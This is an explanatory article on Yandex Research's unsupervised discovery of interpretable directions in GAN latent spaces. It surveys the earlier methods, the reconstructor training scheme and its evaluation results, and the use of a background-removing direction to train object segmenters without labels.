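# Yandex Research's discovery of interpretable directions in GAN latent spaces

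## What was known about directions in image generators before 2020

An interpretable direction is a fixed adjustment to an image generator's input that changes one recognisable thing in any picture the generator produces. One direction might make a face smile, another might move a dog to the left, and another might fade the background. Researchers had known since 2015 that such directions exist, but nearly every method of finding them required someone to name the change in advance. In February 2020, Voynov and Babenko's *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* described a way to find them without deciding beforehand what to look for. One of the directions they found removes the background from a picture, and they used it to train software that separates objects from their surroundings.

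### Generators, latent codes and directions

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives both generated images and real ones and tries to tell them apart. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the idea, likens the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Formally, both networks train on one quantity,

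V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image, G(z) is a generated one, and D gives the probability that an image is real. The discriminator's training pushes V up and the generator's training pushes it down. Once training ends, the generator can make pictures on its own.

The list of random numbers z is the latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. A code contains far fewer numbers than the image it produces. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used 100 numbers for a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, and later face generators used 512 numbers for 1024 × 1024. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, and what they control is determined during training.

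A generator trained on faces might turn a code z, which is a list of numbers, into a picture of a woman with a neutral expression. Adding ε times h, a fixed list of the same length, to the code produces a slightly different face, G(z + εh). If h is a smile direction, the smile widens as ε increases and fades as ε decreases, while the hair, age and lighting stay the same. The same h should also change the smile on other faces.

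A random h almost never changes only one attribute. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, assumed that each attribute has its own direction n of length one, and that a face's score on that attribute is proportional to the dot product n·z. Under this assumption, adding εh to the code z changes each score in proportion to that attribute's n·h. In 512 dimensions, a random h of length one typically has a dot product of about 0.04, positive or negative, with any given n, so a random shift big enough to bring out a smile will tend to alter age, pose and hair by comparable amounts. A direction that changes several factors at once is called entangled, and one that changes a single factor is called disentangled. Voynov and Babenko gave an example with handwritten digits, where each of two random directions altered several features of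 the digit at once. The individual numbers in the code don't have to correspond to anything nameable either, because GAN training places no restriction on how the generator uses its random input, as Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *InfoGAN*.

### Directions from examples and scores

Radford and colleagues found the first directions by averaging the codes of generated faces that showed a given concept, then adding and subtracting the averages. Single examples gave unstable results, but averaging three was enough. Doing the same sums on pixels produced a blurry overlap of misaligned faces. *GANspection* (2019) reports one of these sums on a later generator, where smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man gives a smiling man. Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from the averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding it to random codes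 reliably rotated the head.

With a labelled dataset the recipe scales up. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed a smile vector as the mean code of smiling faces minus the mean code of unsmiling ones, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. The vector worked, but taking away a smile also made faces look more male. White traced this to the photographs. By White's counts about 40% of the men in CelebA smile, against 53% of the women, so the difference between the two means contains some gender as well as some smile. Repeating examples until the groups balanced removed the effect. (White ran this case on a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generator, but the averaging works the same way on a GAN.)

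Shen and colleagues found directions by fitting a boundary instead of taking the difference of means. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an attribute predictor trained on CelebA's labels. For each attribute, they took the latent codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a hyperplane, or flat boundary, between the two groups. The attribute's direction is the hyperplane's normal, the vector perpendicular to it. The smile boundary correctly classified 96.9% of the clear-cut faces held back from the fitting and 78.5% of another 480,000 random faces, so a single direction captures much, but not all, of what makes a generated face smile.

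The same study measured how entangled the directions were. The smile direction was almost at right angles to those for pose, age, gender and eyeglasses. The last three overlapped, with a cosine of 0.52 between eyeglasses and gender and 0.38 between eyeglasses and age, and adding glasses to a face also changed its age and gender. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. To add glasses without changing gender, they subtract the overlap and move along n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, where n₁ is the glasses direction and n₂ the gender direction. This helps only when the directions of the entangled attributes overlap. They also tried StyleGAN, the generator from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which first converts z into an intermediate code that separates attributes better. In the space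 of these codes, moving along the age direction also added glasses, but the age and glasses directions were nearly perpendicular, so the subtraction had almost no effect.

A direction can also be found using a model's score, without attribute labels. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, took a network that predicts how well people will remember a photograph and used it to find a direction θ in BigGAN, a large generator that covers a thousand categories of object. They adjusted θ until a step of size α raised the predicted memorability by α, averaged over 400,000 random codes. To test θ on people, they had online workers watch a stream of images and press a key at each repeat. The workers caught more repeats with every step along θ. No single visual change accounted for this effect. Objects grew, moved to the centre, and became brighter and rounder, often all together,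 so the direction was entangled even though its effect on memorability was consistent.

### Directions from edits

All of these methods need human labels or a pretrained model. Two groups avoided this requirement in 2019 and early 2020 by noticing that changing a property of an image is easier than measuring it. A few lines of code can enlarge a picture or shift it sideways, regardless of what it shows.

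Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, generated an image, edited it by an amount α, and trained a vector w so that shifting the code reproduces the edit:

w* = argmin E[ L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α)) ],

where L measures the pixel difference between the two images. Researchers call this self-supervised, because the program makes its own targets. It gave working directions for zoom, shift and colour in BigGAN, and straight paths did as well as curved ones. The generator also filled in what the edit left blank. When a daisy moved down the frame, sky appeared above it.

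Jahanian and colleagues also found limits to how far a direction could change an image. A generated Persian cat stopped growing past a certain size, however far the latent code moved. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines. They suspect the training data is the cause, since almost every photographed fire engine is red while sports cars come in many colours. If so, a direction can change a property only about as far as the training photographs vary in it.

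Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, found directions in two stages. First, they moved the object in a generated image by a small amount, searched for a code that reproduces the moved image, and started the next search from that code. They used small steps because searching directly for the final image tends to stall, and they gave fine detail less weight when comparing images because a generator cannot match exact texture. Then they fitted a single axis u to many such sequences of codes, assuming that an object's position depends only on how far the code lies along u. Tests on ten BigGAN categories showed fairly precise control of position and size. The related-work section of the Yandex paper at one point mistakenly credits them with the memorability study.

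Neither method could have found the smile direction, because no short program can turn a neutral face into a smiling one to provide the target image. Voynov and Babenko's main criticism of the existing work was that both supervised and self-supervised searches find only directions that researchers already expect.

### Following the generator's derivatives

One earlier method, which Ramesh, Choi and LeCun introduced in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018), used neither labels nor edits. They began by asking which tiny step from a given code z₀ changes the picture most.

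The generator's Jacobian J is the table of derivatives that shows how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the code. A tiny step v changes the picture by about Jv, which has size ‖Jv‖ = √(vᵀJᵀJv). Among steps of the same length, the largest change comes from a step along the leading eigenvector of the matrix M = JᵀJ, which is also the leading right-singular vector of J. (The Yandex paper calls these "left eigenvectors" of the Jacobian.) The second eigenvector gives the largest change among steps perpendicular to the first, and so on. The resulting changes in the picture are also perpendicular to one another, which keeps them distinct without the labels that other methods use for this.

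J changes from code to code, so the eigenvectors are accurate only near z₀. To follow the first eigenvector further, the algorithm takes a small step along it, recomputes M at the new code, finds the first eigenvector there, flips its sign if it points backwards, and steps again. This traces a curved path. In a generator of bedrooms, following one such path rotated the camera view while the room's contents stayed in place. A reviewer of a later paper, *GANSpace* (NeurIPS 2020), called the earlier work the first evidence they knew of linking interpretability to the generator's spectrum, meaning these eigenvectors and their eigenvalues.

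However, Ramesh and colleagues' method does not yield a reusable direction, such as one that adds a smile to any face. On faces, the first eigenvector changed head angle, gender, hair length or hair colour, depending on the starting code. Editing a new image therefore requires tracing a new path, and computing and decomposing a new matrix at every step. Voynov and Babenko object that this takes too much memory and running time, and that the paths typically mix factors, changing lighting and geometry together. Ramesh and colleagues report local changes in "only one or two attributes at a time", but a whole path can change more. On a dataset of simple white shapes, their first path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and began to rotate it. The method ranks steps by how much they change the pixels, which does not ensure that a step with a large effect changes only one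 attribute.

### Building a disentangled generator instead

The alternative to searching a finished generator is to train one whose inputs mean something from the start. Chen and colleagues split the input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and added a network that tries to recover c from the finished image. The generator earns a reward when the recovery succeeds, which amounts to raising a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the image, that is, on how much the image reveals about c. This keeps the generator from ignoring c. On handwritten digits, with no labels, a ten-valued code came to select the digit, with a 5% error rate when matched to digit types, and two continuous codes came to control slant and width. (A network that guesses the hidden input is also at the centre of the 2020 method.)

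β-VAE starts from the variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder that compresses an image into a code together with a decoder that rebuilds the image. As *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) sets out, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes for deviating from a standard normal distribution, in which every number is independent of the rest. With β = 1, this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. A higher β encourages the numbers in the code to represent separate factors, but it also reduces the information the code holds, which makes the reconstructed images less accurate.

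Ramesh and colleagues also trained a generator of this kind, with a penalty that aligns the eigenvectors with the individual numbers in the code. They compared models on the dataset of white shapes, using a test in which a simple classifier identifies from the codes which factor differs between two images. β-VAE scored 99.2, their own model 92.3 and InfoGAN 73.5, though they concede that a stabilising trick they used might have lifted InfoGAN's result. The test doesn't measure picture quality, and variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. Voynov and Babenko doubted that any disentangled generator could yet match BigGAN's quality, which is a good reason to look for directions in a generator that already produces good images.

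In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible unless both the model and the data have some built-in bias. Their theorem concerns training from scratch, but the problem seems to apply to searching for directions too. A search without labels needs a criterion for choosing some directions over others, such as the Jacobian method's criterion of large, perpendicular changes in pixels. People then have to check whether they can name the chosen directions.

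Andrey Voynov and Artem Babenko had begun with a purpose-built generator. Both worked at Yandex, the Russian search and technology company whose machine-learning laboratory is Yandex Research, and Babenko was also at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. *RPGAN* (Voynov and Babenko, December 2019) presented a GAN that uses no random code. Its generator holds many copies of each layer and makes each image by choosing one copy of each layer at random. Five layers with 40 copies each allow about 102 million combinations. Voynov and Babenko could see what a layer does by changing the copy used there and keeping the other layers fixed. On three datasets, early layers mostly affected viewpoint and position, middle layers the content, and the last layers colour. The analysis needed no labels, but it required training a special generator first.

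## The 2020 method and what its experiments showed

Voynov and Babenko searched for directions that are easy to tell apart. If a second network can identify from two pictures which direction leads from one to the other, the directions must have distinct effects, and the researchers hoped that people could also name those effects. The final version of their paper appeared in July 2020 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

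### The training procedure

The method trains a matrix A and a reconstructor R while keeping the weights of an existing generator G frozen. A has d rows and K columns, where d is the length of a latent code, and each column is a candidate direction. R is an ordinary image-recognition network with a modified input and output. Training needs no photographs because G generates all the images.

For each training example, the program draws a random code z, a column number k from 1 to K, and a shift size ε between −6 and 6. (It moves any size closer to zero than 0.5 out to 0.5, since tiny shifts hardly change the picture.) The generator then produces the pair G(z) and G(z + A(εe_k)). Here e_k is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k, so A(εe_k) is simply column k multiplied by ε. The reconstructor receives both pictures stacked into one input and gives two outputs: a probability for each of the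 K columns, and an estimate ε̂ of the shift size. Training minimises

E[ −ln p_k + λ·|ε − ε̂| ], with λ = 0.25,

where p_k is the probability R gives to the true column. The first term is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for classifiers, and the second is the absolute error in the shift size.

Suppose the generator produces images of handwritten digits, K is 64, and the program has picked column 17 and a shift of 3. The reconstructor gives column 17 a probability of 0.5 and estimates the shift at 2.4. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, the error in the shift is 0.6, and the loss is 0.693 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.843. An untrained reconstructor that spread its probability evenly over the 64 columns would have a cross-entropy of ln 64, or 4.16.

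The loss of 0.843 can fall if the reconstructor gets better at recognising the effect of column 17, or if column 17 changes so that its effect is easier to recognise. If columns 17 and 30 both thicken the pen stroke, no reconstructor can do better than give them equal probability. But the program also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to A, working backwards through R and the frozen generator, and uses it to turn one of the two columns towards a different effect, perhaps slant. Yandex Research's *What deep generative models can do with images* describes the procedure as a game the generative model plays with itself. The game is cooperative, unlike GAN training, because A and R are trained to minimise the same loss.

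This has an interpretation in terms of information. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, trained new generators with a closely related objective, and they give the bound

I(x₁, x₂; k) ≥ H(k) + E[ln q(k | x₁, x₂)].

The left side is the mutual information between a pair of images and the index k of what changed between them. H(k) is the uncertainty about k before seeing the images, and q is the probability given by the recognising network. With 64 equally likely columns, H(k) is 6 bits. An average cross-entropy of 0.693 nats is 1 bit, so the pair would carry at least 5 of the 6 bits. Lowering the cross-entropy raises this minimum. InfoGAN uses the same kind of bound, but with a single image instead of a pair.

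This setup gives a fairly good reason to expect the directions to be interpretable in the sense that each has a consistent effect across images. Since z is different every time, a column that widened the smile on one face and darkened the hair on the next would be hard to recognise. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022), which applied the method to medical scans, gives the same reason for expecting directions that affect all images equally. There is less reason to expect each direction to change only one factor, because a column that always widens the smile and lightens the hair is easy to recognise as long as no other column does the same. Voynov and Babenko write only that the directions will "hopefully" affect a single factor, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

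### Two shortcuts and how the design blocks them

With no restriction on A, training can reach a low loss with directions that are useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko often saw the columns of A grow very long. When a shift c is long enough, the random code z hardly matters, and G(z + c) is nearly the same picture for every z. Each column then produces its own picture, which the reconstructor can learn to recognise.

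They tried two remedies. The simpler one divides each column by its length, so every column has length one and ε alone sets the size of the shift. A shift of 6 is then about half the typical length of a 128-number code, which is √128 ≈ 11.3. The stricter one also makes the columns perpendicular to one another, and therefore orthonormal.

Ordinary gradient steps would soon spoil perpendicular columns, so the program never adjusts them directly. It adjusts a d × d matrix S that is skew-symmetric (Sᵀ = −S) and takes the first K columns of its exponential,

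exp(S) = I + S + S²/2! + S³/3! + …

The transpose of exp(S) is exp(−S), which is also its inverse, so the columns of exp(S) are orthonormal whatever values S holds. In two dimensions, S contains a single free number θ and exp(S) is a rotation by θ. In BigGAN's 120 dimensions there are 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 free numbers. The exponential only produces matrices with determinant +1, which costs nothing here because ε can be negative as well as positive. (The supplement calls the map from S to rotations one-to-one. It isn't, since θ and θ + 2π give the same rotation, but the method only needs every rotation to be reachable.)

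Both remedies, unit-length columns and orthonormal columns, worked and found similar sets of directions. Unit-length columns allow a wider range of possible sets. Orthonormal columns gave more varied results on AnimeFaces and BigGAN but no benefit on MNIST or CelebA-HQ, and Voynov and Babenko don't recommend them for all data.

Limiting the length doesn't remove the second shortcut. Even a unit-length direction can turn every image into one fixed image once the shift is large enough, and such a direction is very easy to classify. The ε term penalizes this. If all shifts of 1 to 6 along a column end in the same picture, the reconstructor can't recover the shift size from it. Its best estimate for positive shifts is then about 3, which misses by about 1.5 on average and adds 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.37 to the loss, however good the classification becomes. A direction whose effect grows steadily with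 ε avoids this penalty.

Neither safeguard seems to be enough alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. They kept the estimate of shift size but could not constrain the shifts in the same way, and every sample collapsed to a fixed pattern until they added a discriminator.

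Shifts within the range used in training do little damage to BigGAN's images. Voynov and Babenko measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Unshifted images scored 10.2. Shifts of 6 along four of the learned directions gave scores between 11.0 and 15.1. At 12, twice the training range, changing the lighting gave scores of 13.0 to 15.3, but moving the object vertically raised the score above 40.

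### Scores on four generators

Voynov and Babenko tested the method on four generators of increasing difficulty. The first two were small GANs, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST (32 × 32 pixels, K = 64) and the other on the cartoon faces of AnimeFaces (64 × 64, K = 128). The third was ProgGAN, trained on CelebA-HQ to produce 1024 × 1024 celebrity faces. Its latent codes have 512 numbers, but the reconstructor was noticeably less accurate with K = 512, so they used K = 200. The fourth was BigGAN at 128 × 128 pixels, with K = 120. They ran the method for 100,000 training steps on each generator except ProgGAN, where they used 200,000.

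Voynov and Babenko report two main measures. Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of shifts for which the reconstructor correctly predicts the column. The mean opinion score (MOS) comes from eleven human raters' yes-or-no judgments of whether individual directions were interpretable. Zhang and colleagues, who followed the same procedure with 16 raters, specified that a direction scores 1 only if the change is smooth, consistent across all the example images, and easy to interpret. For comparison, Voynov and Babenko also trained reconstructors on two sets of fixed directions: random directions and the coordinate axes, each of which changes one number in the code.

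| | MNIST | AnimeFaces | CelebA-HQ | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RCA, coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RCA, learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| MOS, random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MOS, coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| MOS, learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The learned directions have the highest RCA on every generator, but this is almost guaranteed because the method trains them to maximise what RCA measures, and the random directions and axes had no such training. RCA is also a poor guide to what people can interpret. On AnimeFaces, a reconstructor could identify random directions 85% of the time, but the raters found none of them interpretable. Of Zhang and colleagues' four models, the digit model had the lowest RCA (0.77) and the highest MOS (0.52), while the CelebA-HQ model had the highest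 RCA (0.93) and the lowest MOS (0.28).

The reconstructor may recognize directions that look like a jumble to a person partly because it trains on so many examples. At 128 pairs per step, the MNIST reconstructor trains on nearly 13 million pairs, while a person sees a handful of pictures. Zhu and colleagues designed their own measure to address this concern. They train a new network on as few as 100 image pairs and test it on 9,900 others, reasoning that an entangled direction may also have a stable pattern, but one that a network can't learn from a few examples.

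The human ratings are therefore the better test, and the improvement they measured varied by dataset. On MNIST it was large, from 0.06 for random directions to 0.47. In snapshots taken during training, moving along one column at first changed which digit appeared, but by the end it mainly changed the stroke thickness. On AnimeFaces the score rose from zero to 0.26, so about a quarter of the learned directions were interpretable, compared with none of the random ones.

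On the two larger generators, the learned directions scored only slightly higher on average than the better baseline. They scored 0.30 on CelebA-HQ, against 0.29 for random directions, and 0.69 on BigGAN, against 0.66 for the coordinate axes. The tables have no error bars. If each direction counts as one independent yes or no, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05 for CelebA-HQ, with two sets of 200 directions, and about 0.06 for BigGAN, with two sets of 120, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero. BigGAN's axes were also far more interpretable than one would expect, given that nobody assigned them meanings.

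For BigGAN, variety is a better argument for the method. Voynov and Babenko had the raters sort the interpretable directions by type. Among the random directions, 84% were geometric, all of them zooms. The coordinate axes mostly affected colour (45%) or texture (38%), with 17% geometric. The learned directions were 45% geometric, 20% colour and 35% texture. A user who wants to move or rotate an object would have more options among the learned directions than among the axes, even though people can interpret about the same share of each.

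The results for faces are harder to defend. Raters accepted 29% of random directions, which is odd because a random shift in a 512-dimensional space ought to change many attributes at once. They may have accepted changes that a stricter test would show to be entangled. Sreelatha, Kappiyath and Sumitra applied a stricter test in *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs* (2021), using the released code and the same generators, and found the learned directions "quite entangled" on both CelebA-HQ and AnimeFaces. For CelebA-HQ, they shifted 2,000 generated faces along the direction for an attribute such as age or smile, and used attribute predictors to measure how much that attribute and the others changed. The sum of the squared intended changes was only 1.43 times the sum of the squared side effects. Further training, in which a new network learned to rank shifts by size, raised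 the ratio to 3.73. It also raised the rate at which a face-recognition program matched the edited face to the original from 73% to 94%.

### The number of directions and the weight on shift size

K has to be chosen in advance, and Voynov and Babenko expected small values to do worse. With few columns, classification is easy, and the reconstructor can succeed without the columns becoming disentangled. BigGAN bears this out:

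| BigGAN | K = 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Interpretable directions | 5 | 9 | 23 | 68 | 83 |
| RCA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The reconstructor was almost perfect at K = 15, where raters could interpret less than a third of the directions, and performed worst at K = 120, where they could interpret more than two thirds. Competition between columns seems to help. On MNIST, however, going from 16 to 128 columns raised the number of interpretable directions from 8 to 59 but not their share. The MOS was 0.50 with 16 columns, peaked at 0.58 with 32, and was 0.46 with 128. Voynov and Babenko also report that large K often produces duplicate directions, so the counts overstate its benefit.

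In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021), Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, including Babenko, compared the reconstructor method with three other unsupervised searches on artificial images whose true factors, such as shape and colour, are known. They measured the mutual information gap, which is high when each factor shows up mainly in one number of the representation. The reconstructor method came last on three of the four datasets, scoring 0.073 on one where the others scored 0.155 to 0.198. But they set it to learn only ten directions and trained it for 5,000 steps, and they suggest the small number of directions as a possible cause. The other methods rank their directions, so one can take the top ten, whereas the columns of A come in no particular order.

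The tests on λ, all on MNIST, confirm that the ε term helps prevent collapsing directions. Without it (λ = 0), such directions appeared and the MOS fell from 0.47 to 0.27. RCA stayed at 0.88, so it doesn't reflect this failure. Too much weight on the term is also harmful. At λ = 2, the MOS was 0.25 and RCA 0.75, and the directions became similar to one another, for instance all performing a zoom, presumably because zooming makes the size of a shift easy to estimate.

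### An automatic score and ten minutes of looking

Human raters are expensive, and Voynov and Babenko also devised an automatic score for single directions, called direction variation naturalness. The idea is that a natural factor, such as stroke thickness, should divide real images as cleanly as generated ones. The computation goes as follows:

1. Generate images shifted by +6 and by −6 along the direction, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.
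2. Apply this classifier to real images, so that each one gets a label of plus or minus.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch on the real images with those labels.
4. Test the second classifier on the generated images from the first step. Its accuracy is the score.

An earlier version of the paper used this score as a main measure. The final version relies on the human ratings and moves the score to the supplement, which looks like the right decision. On MNIST, the learned directions average 0.95, but random ones reach 0.87 even though the raters accepted only 6% of them. A direction that makes digits both thicker and more slanted can still divide real digits consistently, so a high score doesn't rule out entanglement. On ImageNet, the photographs used to train BigGAN, learned and random directions both average 0.71. The coordinate axes score lowest, at 0.65, although people found them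 more than three times as interpretable as the random directions.

The method does better by this score on CelebA-HQ, where the average rises from 0.56 for random directions to 0.66, and the average of the best 50 rises from 0.64 to 0.82. Perhaps the best learned directions are better than the best random ones, but the MOS obscures this because it averages over all directions. For someone who needs a few good editing controls, the best directions matter more than the average.

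A person still has to find those few. Voynov and Babenko sorted the columns by the naturalness score, generated a row of images for each with ε running from −9 to 9, and looked through the rows for interesting changes. This took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions, far less work than labelling a dataset. The names "thickness", "zoom" and "background removal" come from this inspection, since training produces only numbered columns.

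## From removing backgrounds to segmenting objects without labels

One of the directions that the reconstructor method found in BigGAN turns the background white and leaves the object almost unchanged. Voynov and Babenko saw that it could replace a slow kind of manual work. To train a program that separates objects from their surroundings, people normally have to mark every pixel of thousands of photographs. With this direction, a generator can produce both the pictures and the markings. (LatentCLR, a later search method, also found a direction that removes the background.)

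### Masks from a white background

A saliency mask marks each pixel of an image as main object or background. To make one, the program generates an image from a code z and an object class c, then generates a second image from the shifted code. It averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel in the second image and compares the result with a threshold:

Mask = [G(z + h_bg, c) < 0.95].

The brackets equal 1 where the statement is true and 0 where it is false, and intensities run from 0 to 1. Grass that goes from 0.4 to 0.98 counts as background, while a dark coat that stays at 0.3 counts as object. The rule uses only the shifted image, so any part of an object that was already above 0.95 would also count as background.

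Voynov and Babenko used pairs of images and masks to train a U-Net, a standard segmentation network. The U-Net learns to predict the mask from the original image alone, so it also works on real photographs, which have no latent code to shift. They tested it on ECSSD, a collection of 1,000 photographs of complex scenes. To make the training images resemble ECSSD's, they ran an ImageNet classifier over ECSSD's training photographs, counted how often each class appeared among its top five predictions, and generated images only from the most frequent quarter of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also dropped images whose mask covered less than 5% or more than half of the picture.

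The trained U-Net had a mean absolute error of 0.099 on ECSSD, which is the average difference between a pixel's predicted value and its true value of 0 or 1. A network that made only yes-or-no decisions would get about one pixel in ten wrong at this score. Voynov and Babenko call the result competitive with methods that use the same amount of supervision. They describe their method as weakly supervised because BigGAN and the classifier had both trained on ImageNet's class labels, though nobody had marked pixels to train the U-Net.

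The direction also fails on images of the class "coral reef", which have no clear foreground object, by blanking the whole picture. This does little harm to the training data, because a blank picture gives an empty mask, which the 5% limit removes. But it suggests that the direction depends on the generator already separating objects from backgrounds. The generator could have learned to do this from the class labels, since a label such as "beagle" refers to the dog and not to the lawn.

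### Finding a segmenting direction in BigBiGAN

In *Big GANs Are Watching You*, Voynov, Morozov and Babenko tested whether the labels were necessary. They posted the paper in June 2020 and published a revised version at ICML 2021 as *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*. They replaced BigGAN with BigBiGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. BigBiGAN also has an encoder, a network that maps an image back to a latent code.

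The researchers ran the reconstructor method on BigBiGAN with 120 directions and its default settings. None of the directions clearly removed the background, but one made the object lighter and the background darker, and this contrast is enough to tell the two apart. In the June 2020 version, they found this direction, which they named "saliency lighting", by looking through the candidates.

The ICML version defines what they were looking for. A direction h is segmenting if two affine colour maps, A₁ and A₂, can account for the change it makes, with one map applying to the object and the other to the background. An affine colour map multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by a 3 × 3 matrix and adds a constant colour, so it has 12 adjustable numbers. The restoration loss measures how well the two maps reproduce the shifted image from the original. In outline it is

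L(h) = min over A₁, A₂ of E[ min( d(A₁x, y), d(A₂x, y) ) ],

where x and y are the colours of the same pixel before and after the shift, d is the difference between two colours, and the average runs over pixels and random codes. Each pixel uses whichever map comes closer. A direction that moves or reshapes the object will score badly, because no recolouring of a pixel can predict what moves into its place.

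The loss makes it possible to choose among the 120 candidates automatically, but a low loss can't be sufficient by itself. If a direction barely changes the picture, the picture is easy to restore with two maps that both leave every colour unchanged. A useful direction must therefore also have two different maps.

For the chosen direction they differ a great deal. The first published map takes a grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.79, 0.71), which is lighter and slightly yellow. The second takes the same pixel to about (0.06, −0.01, −0.06), which is much darker. The mask then follows from a comparison of the two images in greyscale:

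M = [G(z + h) > G(z)],

with a shift of length 5. The mask marks the pixels that brighten, so the first grey pixel belongs to the object and the second to the background. This is the reverse of the BigGAN rule, where brightening to white is the sign of background. It also needs no fixed threshold, and a white object poses less of a problem because each pixel is compared with its own earlier value.

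### Choosing and cleaning the training images

Random codes give BigBiGAN images of every kind, many of them unlike the photographs in a given test. Voynov and colleagues therefore passed real, unlabelled photographs through the encoder and sampled codes near the results:

z = E(I) + αξ,

where E(I) is the code of a real image I and ξ is random noise. For large sets such as ImageNet they used α = 0. For small ones they used α = 0.2, which moves a 120-number code by about 0.2 × √120 ≈ 2.2, compared with a typical length of about 11 for a random code.

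On a small dataset of bird photographs, sampling exactly at the encoded images gave worse results than using random codes, probably because the U-Net kept training on the same 10,000 pictures. Adding noise gave better results than either method.

Three filters then clean up the data:

- The size filter rejects an image if the mask covers more than half of it.
- The histogram filter rejects an image if its shifted version has too little contrast. It sorts the grey values into 12 bins, smooths the counts, and requires every peak to lie in the darkest or the lightest bin.
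- The connected-components filter keeps the image but deletes any separate patch of the mask smaller than a fifth of the largest patch.

The U-Net trained for 12,000 steps with 95 generated images per step, or about 1.1 million images in all. Training took seven hours on two consumer graphics cards. Voynov and colleagues tuned the training settings on held-out generated images, so tuning didn't require labelled photographs either.

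### Scores on five benchmarks

The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the area they cover together. A perfect mask scores 1. If the prediction covers the whole object and an equal area of background, it scores 0.5.

| IoU | CUB birds | Flowers | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method compared | 0.555 | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.392 | 0.433 |
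| BigBiGAN, random codes | 0.683 | 0.540 | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.453 |
| BigBiGAN, codes from real images | 0.710 | 0.804 | 0.684 | 0.511 | 0.464 |

The earlier scores on birds and flowers come from OneGAN and ReDO, which each train a special GAN to separate objects from backgrounds. Voynov and colleagues beat both with an existing generator. The gain on birds is large, and the standard deviation over ten runs was only 0.007. On flowers, the method beats ReDO only with codes from the encoder, and falls far behind it with random codes. A program also generated the ground-truth masks for flowers automatically.

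On the three saliency benchmarks, ECSSD, DUTS and DUT-OMRON, Voynov and colleagues compared their method with hand-designed ones that use rules about colour contrast and image borders. They left out the deep-learning methods because those start from networks trained with labels. Their method did clearly better than the hand-designed ones on ECSSD and DUTS, but its advantage was small on DUT-OMRON, where one hand-designed method classified slightly more pixels correctly (86.5% against 86.0%).

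They also compared their method with systems that learn from class labels alone to draw a box around an object, and describe the results as on par. Their method scored slightly higher on OpenImages (0.638 against 0.630) and about 0.04 lower on both ImageNet (0.614 against 0.654) and birds (0.742 against 0.781), which is still good for a method that used no labels.

The ablation, which adds the components one at a time, shows where the saliency scores come from:

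| IoU | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes, no filters | 0.626 | 0.454 | 0.389 |
| + codes from ImageNet photographs | 0.657 | 0.483 | 0.413 |
| + size filter | 0.670 | 0.499 | 0.443 |
| + histogram filter | 0.670 | 0.503 | 0.450 |
| + connected components | 0.684 | 0.511 | 0.464 |

Voynov and colleagues consider the codes from real photographs the most important addition. This is true on ECSSD and DUTS. On DUT-OMRON, however, the size filter adds more than the codes, and the three filters together add about twice as much. Even the plain version beats the hand-designed methods on ECSSD and DUTS, so most of the success on those two datasets comes from the direction itself.

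A further test, with the saliency network U²-Net, suggested that the quality of the generated images mainly limited the segmenter's performance. If so, a better generator should give a better segmenter without any other change.

### How unsupervised the method is

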